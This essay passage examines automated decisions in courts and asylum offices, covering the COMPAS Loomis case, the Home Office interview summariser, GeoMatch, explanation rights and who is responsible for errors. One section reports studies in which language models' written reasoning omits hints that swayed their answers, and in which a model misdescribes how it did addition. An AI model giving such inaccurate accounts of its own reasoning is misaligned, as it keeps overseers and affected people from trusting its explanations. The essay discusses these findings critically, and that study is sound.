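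Outsiders have found the tools hard to examine. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to include in a summary. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a separate dispute over material from the pilots, the information regulator backed the Home Office because the material concerned policy-making and some of it was confidential. The Home Office plans no independent audit because it considers the tools to be at an early stage, but that reason is weakened by the fact that it has already given them to every caseworker.

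An inspection could settle much of the dispute. The borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year, but told *WIRED* that he can't confirm any until he publishes his plans. His office said it knew of the concerns. His last inspection ended in December 2025, before the summarisation tool had reached most caseworkers, so his criticism of uneven reliability applied only to the policy search.

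### Sorting, flagging and recognising

Software is used in immigration decisions for more than summaries. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026) lists British systems, some in use and some on trial, that estimate the age of asylum seekers and prioritise immigration cases. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* adds searches of mobile phones and automatic flags for suspected sham marriages. None of these formally decides who is a refugee, but an age estimate comes close to deciding whether a claimant gets the protections given to children, because claimants whom officials take for adults lose them.

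Visa offices were sorting applications by computer well before language models. Until 2020 the Home Office used a program that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the program after campaigners sued. Britain now automates much of the work on electronic travel authorisations, which visitors who don't need a visa must get before they travel. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* describes lawyers whose clients were refused because of old visa refusals that should not have counted. A rule that bars people with certain criminal records, however old, causes similar problems. The computer applies that rule correctly, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it without exceptions.

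Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect recognition since 2017. An applicant without papers describes a picture aloud, and software estimates which dialect he is speaking, as a clue to where he comes from. Developers can test the software on speakers whose dialect they know, but the officer wants to know the applicant's country, and people in different countries can share a dialect. Even a program that identified dialects perfectly may classify the speech of a Syrian who grew up among Iraqis as Iraqi. In the United States, the immigration service has used software that searches asylum applications for passages that also appear in other people's applications. Shared wording may mean that a story was invented, or that two honest applicants used the same translator.

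### Language models as immigration officers

No asylum office is known to let a language model grant or refuse claims, but researchers have asked models to choose between immigrants. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) presented 10,000 pairs of invented applicants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the models to act as American immigration officers and pick the applicant in each pair with the better case for admission. The profiles varied in nine ways, including education, country of origin, job plans and reason for applying. Mao and Zhao copied the design from an earlier experiment with ordinary Americans so they could compare the models' choices with people's.

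The applicant's plans for work had the largest effect on the choices of both the models and the people. GPT-4 was 97.5 percent more likely to choose someone with a contract from an American employer than someone who would look for a job after arriving. It was only 15.6 percent more likely to choose someone fleeing persecution than someone joining family, and people were 11.6 percent more likely to do so. GPT-4 also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without permission, while people rejected far fewer of these applicants. Both models showed biases about nationality and favoured privileged applicants.

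Mao and Zhao regard the similarity to human choices as evidence that such models could be useful in immigration work. It is weak evidence that they would be useful in asylum decisions. Under the Refugee Convention, a job offer has no bearing on whether someone is a refugee, and many refugees have no lawful way to enter the country where they seek safety. The models were not breaking these rules, because the prompt asked only which case was "better" without defining the word, and their choices reflected something like an employer's view of immigration.

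The two models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently. Any model's standard for a good decision will still come from its instructions or its training, and claimants in Britain can't read the instructions for summarising their interviews.

### Matching refugees to places

The strongest evidence for computers in this field concerns people who have already received protection. Switzerland distributes them among its 26 cantons, or regions, and mostly doesn't let them move to another. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, a program that recommends a canton for each individual or family.

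GeoMatch has a separate model for each canton that predicts how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work there. The models use only a few facts, such as age, gender, nationality, native language and family size. GeoMatch then looks for the set of placements with the highest total predicted employment, within the quotas that fix how many refugees of each origin go to each canton.

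An invented example shows how this can help without sending more people to the richest cantons. Geneva and Zurich have one place each. Amina, who speaks French, would probably work 30 percent of the time in Geneva and 15 percent in Zurich, where people speak German. Yusuf would work 22 percent of the time in Geneva and 20 percent in Zurich. Their figures add up to 50 if Amina goes to Geneva and Yusuf to Zurich, and to 37 if they swap. Each canton takes one refugee either way. Yusuf would also do slightly better in Geneva, but the program sends him to Zurich because Amina gains more from Geneva than he does.

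Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave each eligible case either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind a case had received. The officers had legal authority over the decision and could overrule any recommendation, but they followed 97 percent of them.

Among the first 2,000 cases, adults whose canton had been drawn at random worked in 22.3 percent of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, from about 8 months of work to about 8.8. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. After three years, 47.7 percent of the randomly placed cases had at least one adult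 in work, and GeoMatch raised that share by 5.2 points. Language courses with similar effects take hundreds of hours, while running GeoMatch costs an estimated 50 Swiss francs per adult. Bansak and colleagues calculate that the state gets back about 1,300 francs more than it spends.

Swiss officials normally use a database to place these refugees, without meeting them and mostly without considering their wishes, so GeoMatch only had to improve on something close to random assignment. The trial doesn't show that it would do better than an officer who met each family and knew the local employers. The test was hard in other ways, though, because the program had no data on anyone's education, work experience or command of German or French, and the quotas left it little room to choose.

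The authority also chose employment as the goal. A refugee might prefer a canton where her sister lives to one where she would find work a month sooner, and the trial didn't measure whether people were happier where the program sent them. Officials could add happiness as a goal and use later surveys to check whether the program met it.

The year-by-year results are the most instructive for asylum. GeoMatch had no detectable effect on refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021, but added 3.9 points for those who arrived in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they had warned that the pandemic might upset the predictions because the models had learned from the pre-pandemic labour market. A coup can change who is in danger in a country even faster than a pandemic changes who finds work. The Swiss authority could track every refugee's employment month by month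 and retrain the models about four times a year. An asylum office with an outdated model of persecution would keep refusing people and hear very little about what happened to them.

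## What is lost when nobody understands the criteria?

The photographer at the street market may not know why her camera chose 1/500 of a second. Perhaps its software detected a cyclist, or perhaps she set it to favour fast shutter speeds last week and forgot. If she hopes to manage without the automatic mode one day, she loses a chance to learn, because she can't learn from a choice she doesn't understand. Otherwise she loses little, because she can look at the picture, and if she likes it, the reasons for the setting hardly matter.

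Defendants and asylum claimants can't check a decision by its result, as a photographer can by looking at the picture. In Moor's view, people must then judge the decision by its justification. But a computer can apply criteria that nobody in the courtroom or the asylum office could state, let alone justify.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity, which means that people can't know or follow a system's criteria. A company or government may keep the criteria secret. People may lack the training to read them. Or the system may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access can't follow how it reaches a result.

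Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and a defendant can hire a statistician to read a published one. Neither step helps much when a system is too complex to understand. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes systems whose procedures are unavailable even to their designers, because the procedures emerge from the interaction between the code and the training data.

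COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, since its formula seems to be little more than a weighted sum. The Home Office's summariser is opaque in all three ways. The department won't release the prompt, few caseworkers know how a language model works, and no engineer could trace a sentence in a summary back through the many calculations that produced it.

A judge who uses a score needs to know how much weight it deserves, and the defendant needs to know what to argue against. The public has an interest too, because courts act in its name. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, MINT's notice of his paper. He thinks opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

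### What understanding is for

People who understand the criteria can find errors. The invented car thief's PSA score for a new arrest was 5 out of 6. If a court had dismissed his pending charge the week before, his lawyer could use the scoring guide to subtract the 3 raw points for that charge and show that the correct score was 3. If the formula were secret, she could prove that the charge had been dismissed but not how much his score should change. The asylum claimant whose summary omitted the cellar is worse off still, because he never sees the summary.

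People can also contest the criterion behind a decision, which may be wrong even when every fact is right. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a critical study of automated decision tools, reports that COMPAS draws on answers about school grades and about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. The fullest version of COMPAS also covers whether a person's parents divorced. A lawyer who knows this can argue that nobody should spend longer in prison because his parents divorced. Similarly, an asylum officer may disbelieve a woman because she didn't mention a rape at her first interview. If he gives that reason, her lawyer can bring evidence that victims often delay disclosing rape, but not if the reason is hidden in a score.

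A third use is adapting one's conduct to the rules. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) bases a right to explanation partly on this. It argues that people who live under institutions they didn't choose have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to represent their interests to officials and to act in line with the rules. In criminal justice, this works for only some criteria. A defendant who learns that missed hearings raise his score can attend the next one, but he can't change his age or his childhood. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a policy that burdens some people to benefit others should, where possible, let them avoid the burden by choosing well. Publishing a criterion doesn't meet that demand if it is based on something people can't change.

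In asylum, adapting to the criteria can be a problem, because claimants aren't supposed to change their accounts of the past to fit them. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists "gaming the system" among the objections to full transparency, along with lost privacy and lost trade secrets. This objection is reasonable for a program that looks for suspicious phrases, but weaker for the legal test itself, which is already public and which honest claimants need to know. A woman who believes that only political activists qualify may never mention that her family has threatened to kill her.

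An explanation may help someone accept an unfavorable decision as fair. A prisoner who hears why the judge rejected his excuse at least knows that she considered it. But a false explanation can be just as soothing as a true one, so accepting a decision is poor evidence of understanding the reasons for it.

Not everyone thinks these interests add up to a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, even for a specific bureaucratic decision. This dispute matters more for a bank or an employer than for a criminal court, because a court usually has a legal duty to explain a sentence anyway. The difficult question in court is whether an opaque score can be part of that explanation.

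### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had only driven the car afterwards. In a plea agreement, he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still take them into account.

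Loomis's sentencing report included COMPAS scores for three risks: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report said the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecution asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

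Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, didn't disclose how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. The court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve earlier arrests. It said he could correct any wrong answer and argue that other information showed the scores were inaccurate.

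Letting defendants correct their data only partly solves the problem. If the true number of arrests had been seven, Loomis could have corrected the record, but he couldn't have said whether his score would fall by four points or stay the same.

The secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis objected that COMPAS used gender. He thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The justices approved the use of gender because it made predictions more accurate, without finding out which side was right.

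The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that the company has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest the tool treats minorities unequally, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

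The warnings are sensible but hard to use. A judge who learns that a score may overstate some people's risk doesn't learn by how much, so she can't correct for it. *Supervising Automated Decisions* goes a little too far in concluding that a person who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't give it the right weight, however closely she supervises the tool. Doctors reasonably rely on tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, because they know how often the results are right. A good validation study in Wisconsin might have helped the judge more than the formula would have.

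Even with a good study, a judge who does not know the weights cannot tell how much of a score is new information. The judge in Loomis's case, who did not have the weights, said that the scores had reinforced what he already thought about Loomis's record, and that he would have given exactly the same sentence without them. But according to the company's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history. He may have counted the same arrests twice, once when he read the file and again when he read the score.

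Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her objection. She wanted judges who use such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least let an appeal court see what they thought the score meant.

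### How little the secrecy bought

COMPAS's opacity did little to improve its predictions, though defendants might have to put up with some opacity if the improvement were large. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid later came close to COMPAS's accuracy with just two, age and number of previous convictions.

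More complex methods don't clearly do better either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest this is because machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, while a criminal record contains only a few simple facts. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use for assessing the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

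The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article, she gave a simple example, a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

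The main advantage of this rule is that anyone can see what is wrong with it. It flags an 18-year-old man with a clean record and clears an 18-year-old woman with the same record. A defence lawyer could object to that within a minute of reading the rule, whereas Loomis's lawyer had to argue about gender without knowing how COMPAS used it. People who read the rule still have to decide whether it is fair to count youth or sex against someone, but they know which criteria they are debating.

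Readable models would help less with asylum, because no short list of rules could replace the complex model needed to summarise a long interview. Officials can still make the summaries easier to check by having each sentence cite a page of the transcript. An officer could then verify each sentence without understanding the model, but she would still have to look for omissions, because the references cover only what the summary includes.

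### Is there a double standard?

Judges don't come with a formula either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold computers to a standard that people couldn't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque computer systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
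2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to demand this.

People are often wrong about why they decided something, which supports the first premise. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Judges can also leave out what influenced them. In Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal, none of the judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. Zerilli and colleagues add that appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was truthful. Even a judge who says how much weight she gave each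 factor can't say how her brain arrived at those weights.

For the second premise, they argue that people seldom want that kind of detail. If a friend stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people don't ask about her neurons, because her beliefs and desires explain what she did. Software should offer explanations at about the same level. It might list the facts that raised or lowered a score, show how it treated people with similar characteristics, describe a similar past case, or say what would have changed the result. The car thief could learn that without the pending charge he would have scored 3 instead of 5.

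Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that such explanations sometimes leave out what matters most. They discuss a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. Investigators needed to know that the design of the plane's control software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would leave this out. People can inspect and change the design of software far more easily than that of a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that important decisions should be as transparent as reasonably possible. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should demand more transparency from machines where more is possible.

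They also doubt that every system has reasons people could state. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. A second program can approximate the classifier more simply, but nobody can check whether the approximation captures what produced the result. Peters describes a well-known program that does this, LIME, which varies the inputs to a model and fits a simple formula to the changes in its output. In a medical example, its explanation might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". A doctor can follow this easily, but the original model didn't use the simple formula behind it.

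The aircraft example weakens Zerilli and colleagues' argument less than it seems to. They mainly care about what to tell the person affected, and for risky decisions such as parole they also want regular independent reviews of how well the system performs. An engineer can study the design while the defendant gets an explanation in ordinary terms. Loomis got neither, so his complaint doesn't depend on a double standard, since nobody would be satisfied with a judge who announced a number from one to ten and refused to say how she reached it.

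Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. People's hidden thought processes evolved slowly and are broadly alike, so others know roughly how they go wrong. Computer systems vary much more and can go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. A defence lawyer knows that a judge may be tired or dislike her client's manner, and she can prepare for both. She would be unlikely to guess that a slightly lower temperature setting could stop sympathy from affecting a language model's decisions, as it did with GPT-4.1. This is probably the best reason for asking more of machines than of people, although it would weaken as people gained experience with a particular system.

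Peters also points out that people who give reasons often try to live up to them. A judge who tells a thief that his confession earned him a shorter sentence then has a reason to treat the next confession the same way, and lawyers will remind her of it. A program like LIME explains a model's past output, but the explanation doesn't commit the model to deciding later cases the same way. Peters claims only that living up to stated reasons sometimes makes people more transparent and trustworthy. That caution is justified, because judges' sentences for the same crime vary so much that their stated reasons can't be constraining them tightly.

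### Do a language model's reasons explain its output?

A language model can write reasons as fluently as a judge, and reasons written before its answer can influence that answer. But they may leave out other things that influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

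Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computation inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, and carrying the one is a valid way to add, but the model had used a different method.

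Legal reasons may be just as incomplete. If GPT-4o was biased towards the lower court in the war crimes appeal, as Posner and Saran suspect, a lawyer reading its discussion of precedent would have missed the bias.

Newer models may produce more accurate explanations of their decisions than these do, so a court would have to test the model it actually used. Changing one irrelevant fact, a method researchers use to find bias in sentencing, would work here too. If the sentence changes with the defendant's nationality and the written reasons don't mention nationality, the reasons are incomplete. Nobody can run this test on a judge, because the judge would remember the case.

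### Could a machine meet a court's duty to give reasons?

In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority to bind people depends on reasons for the specific case that a human judge has written and can defend. In his view, statistical systems can't supply these reasons, however accurate they are on average, because they produce correlations.

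This argument is convincing for a bare risk score. "People like you often reoffend" doesn't explain why this man deserves eighteen months. It applies less obviously to a language model's draft, which may discuss the defendant's confession, his victim's losses and the relevant precedents in detail. An appeal court can check whether those reasons are legally sound without knowing who wrote them, and judges already sign opinions their clerks drafted.

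Appeal courts use written reasons as evidence of what the decision-maker considered. Suppose an asylum officer refuses a claim because he finds the claimant's manner evasive, then has a language model draft the refusal letter. The model finds two conflicting dates in the file and bases the letter on them. On appeal, the claimant's lawyer spends her time explaining the dates. She could have attacked the officer's real reason more easily, but the letter doesn't mention it. If the officer had checked the dates himself and decided that they mattered, the letter would have been honest, even if the model had written it.

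An article on Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation for public authorities that use AI. The authority would remain fully responsible for its decision, and people could question it in ordinary language. This is a good rule for the letter the claimant receives. Someone else still has to examine the software, because an official can't explain a fault she doesn't know about.

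### The European ruling on automated decisions

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with both needs in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, argued that trade secrecy protected it from saying more.

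The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, a kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

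Under a similar procedure, a judge in Wisconsin could have examined the COMPAS formula in private and determined how it used gender, even if Loomis never saw the weights. The ruling wouldn't directly help a defendant like him in Europe, though, because the regulation leaves criminal prosecution and punishment to a separate directive. How far the ruling applies to asylum is also uncertain. The right covers decisions that a computer makes on its own, and in an earlier case the court extended this to credit scores that a lender relies on heavily. A government that says its officers read the whole file and decide for themselves will argue that a computer's summary is neither a decision nor comparable to such a score.

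### Bolander's rule

Bolander proposes a stricter test for automation in general. A system that takes over all or part of a task should do it at least as well as before on every measure, and it should always increase transparency, fairness and explainability. He calls this demanding but reasonable. In his view, the Danish software that listens for cardiac arrest passes partly because nobody expects an emergency call-taker to explain exactly which sounds made her suspicious. The software therefore doesn't take away any explanation that people had before.

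The rule would be too strict if it applied to everything. Bolander doubts that a driverless car is necessarily better than a human driver if it crashes less often but in ways nobody can explain. But a passenger might reasonably prefer the car that crashes less often. Banning such cars could cause many deaths, and explaining a crash afterwards would not save its victims.

Bolander's rule makes more sense where nobody can measure the gain from using a computer. If a sentencing system explains its decisions worse than a judge does, its supporters can't cite a number of fairer sentences to make up for it, because nobody can count them. Likewise, the Home Office can count the minutes its asylum summaries save, but not the refugees it wrongly sends home. Showing claimants their summaries before the decision would at least bring the Home Office closer to meeting the rule.

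## Who is responsible when the decision is wrong?

Suppose an asylum office sends a man home because a computer's summary left out part of his story, and soldiers arrest him at the airport. His family will want to know who was responsible. They may get several answers, all true, because "responsible" has several meanings.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams to show that someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. He is causally responsible, since his lorry hit the child, but he doesn't deserve blame, because he did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the accident. Whether he or his insurer has to pay is a matter of legal liability, and two countries could settle it differently without disagreeing about what he did. Most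 people would still expect him to face the parents, tell them what happened and explain what care he had taken. He is answerable, meaning that other people can rightly ask him to explain and justify his conduct, even if he has a perfectly good answer.

A burglar is responsible in all four ways at once, but with computers we often need to separate them, because so many people influence what a computer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was bad, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she tended to ignore them all. Any one of these failings might not have killed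 anyone on its own, which made it hard to identify a single culprit, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Unlike Therac-25, some machines learn, and Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that these create a harder problem. He begins with how people assign responsibility for simpler things. If a woman uses a candle normally and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do, so its owner can control it as long as it does only that. Instructions give the operator of a more complicated machine the same knowledge.

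His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough to foresee it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't control or foresee what it will do in every situation.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

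One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually fall to a minimum, but it can't predict this particular wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so they aren't a defect either. In another example, a robot dog discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the parents should answer for the injury because they switched the dog on.

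This description applies only partly to the systems in courts and asylum offices. The points in the PSA are fixed and public, so anyone can work out in advance what score a defendant will get. A language model that summarises interviews doesn't normally learn from the files it reads. But it is a neural network, and Matthias thinks people lose some control over neural networks because they can't inspect what the networks have learned. The engineers who build a summariser can't predict which sentences it will leave out of a transcript.

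Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and this makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. A legislature can require a company to pay for the damage its product does, whether or not anyone was at fault. The victim would then get compensation, though there might still be nobody to blame.

### Who controls the choice to use a machine?

The claim that makers and users lack control is the weakest part of the argument. They can't control each output, but they do control whether to use the machine, what to use it for and how carefully to check it. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) illustrate this common reply with a drunk driver, who may have had no control over the car when it crashed but had control when he decided to drink. Few people would excuse him because he didn't know whom he would hit, or that he would hit anyone. Similarly, a ministry that has seen its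 specialists reject some summaries in a trial can foresee that others will be bad, even if it doesn't know which ones.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In another footnote, he considers the statistic that 97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their best performance. He says this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible.

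This dismissal is too quick, because an official who knows that a tool fails in 3 percent of cases and uses it anyway has made a choice about the people in that 3 percent. They are entitled to ask why, even though nobody knew who they would be when he chose. He may have a good answer, for example that the old method failed in 6 percent of cases. Matthias also thinks that people can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control. That may be true of controlling the lifts in a tower with sixteen of them, but asylum officers worked for decades without machine-written summaries.

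Part of the gap remains. A ministry could have good reasons for using a tool, test it well, check its work and warn everyone about its limits, and the tool could still make a mistake that leads to a wrongful refusal. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But this can also happen without a learning machine. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a signal that takes 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle is lost in a hole during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss because nobody is to blame.

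### Can someone be answerable without being at fault?

Kiener rejects a different part of Matthias's argument, the assumption that every kind of responsibility requires control and foresight. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The lorry driver caused the harm and, like everyone who drives, had a duty to avoid hitting people. He is therefore answerable, even though he fulfilled that duty as well as anyone could. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Unlike strict liability in law, it doesn't make the driver pay or face punishment, and he can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

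Kiener supports this view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians doesn't end when he hits one. He must do the next best thing, which includes acknowledging his part and answering the parents' questions. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would also be disrespecting the family.

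Kiener says that this is the best account of what the driver owes, though not a conclusive argument. The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the conclusion because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and nothing about the accident reflects the driver's. Another possible objection is that the driver owes the parents kindness rather than an explanation. The dispute matters less for judges and asylum officers because they usually have to give reasons as part of the job, whether or not they have made a mistake.

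If Kiener is right, when a machine causes harm, often too many people are responsible rather than too few. After a fatal accident with a driverless vehicle, they might include the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked that it met the rules, the designers of the warning signals and the person in the vehicle. Kiener calls this "abundance" and admits that it is hard to deal with in practice. Each person can honestly explain one small part and send the victim's family on to the next. The explanation may also be inadequate. "I did my best, but I failed" might be enough from a lorry driver, but not from an asylum office that intends to keep using the same software.

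A few philosophers have considered whether the machine itself could be responsible. Most philosophers still think it can't, according to Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it lacks freedom and the ability to act for reasons. But even a machine that met these conditions would be a poor substitute for a responsible official, because a person whose asylum claim has been wrongly refused needs somebody who can reopen it.

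### A refusal that leaves out the torture

In an invented case, a trade unionist tells an asylum interviewer that soldiers held him for two days and released him without charge. Much later, she asks why he didn't see a doctor. He answers, on page 31 of the transcript, that the soldiers had burned the soles of his feet, so he couldn't walk, and that the hospital reported such injuries to the army.

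The ministry has a summarising tool that a supplier built on another company's language model. The supplier instructed the model to report what the claimant says about persecution in no more than 400 words. The summary reads: "The claimant was detained for two days and released without charge. He did not seek medical treatment." The caseworker refuses the claim, reasoning that a short detention without ill-treatment doesn't suggest the army is still interested in him. Ten months later, the claimant's lawyer shows page 31 to an appeal judge, who allows the appeal.

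The rules required the caseworker to read the whole transcript. Her manager also required her to decide two claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gave her 225 minutes for each. She needed about 120 minutes to write a decision and 60 to look up conditions in the claimant's country. That left 45 minutes for a transcript that takes about 70 to read carefully.

| | What they knew | What they could change | What they must answer for |
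|---|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker** | A machine wrote the summary, and she had to read the transcript too | Whether to read it, ask for more time or complain | Signing a decision that said she had considered all the evidence |
| **Manager** | Two decisions a day left too little time for reading | The target, and which claims got extra time | Enforcing a target that officers could meet only by breaking the rules |
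| **Minister** | Some summaries in the trial had left out important facts | Whether to use the tool, how much to check it and whether claimants saw their summaries | Introducing the tool, and assuring Parliament that officers read everything |
| **Supplier** | A 400-word limit forces omissions, and its tests looked only for false statements | The instructions, the tests and whether summaries cited pages | Not testing for missing accounts of torture, and not warning the ministry |
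| **Model developer** | Its model sometimes drops details from long documents, but not how this ministry would use it | The model, and what it told customers about the model's limits | Whether it described those limits honestly |

None of the five wanted this result or knew what was on page 31. But each could have done something to make the mistake less likely, so it would be strange to say that nobody was responsible.

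The caseworker is the easiest to blame because her name is on the letter. She would deserve most of the blame if she had had time to follow the rules and had gone home early instead. But she was 25 minutes short on every claim, or more than four hours in a week of ten claims, so she could have followed the rules only by missing the target. She still shouldn't have signed a statement that she knew was false. The manager deserves more blame than she does if he knew how short of time she was and enforced the target anyway, but less if the minister had set the target and refused his requests for more staff.

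The minister couldn't have foreseen this omission. But he knew that some claimants would lose important facts, and he could have let them read their summaries before the decision. The trade unionist would have noticed at once that his summary didn't mention his feet. The supplier could have found the problem by writing test transcripts that mention torture in unexpected places and checking whether the summaries included it. The developer has the weakest connection to the refusal. On Kiener's account, whether it is answerable depends on whether it had a duty to guard against this kind of harm. That duty is easier to deny for a company that sells a general-purpose model than for one that advertises it to asylum offices.

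Legal liability would be assigned differently. The usual remedy for a wrongful refusal is a new decision, which the ministry has to accept whatever happens to the caseworker. The ministry might be able to recover money from the supplier if the contract promised a certain level of accuracy. The man could get asylum without anyone compensating him for his ten months of waiting or explaining why he had to wait.

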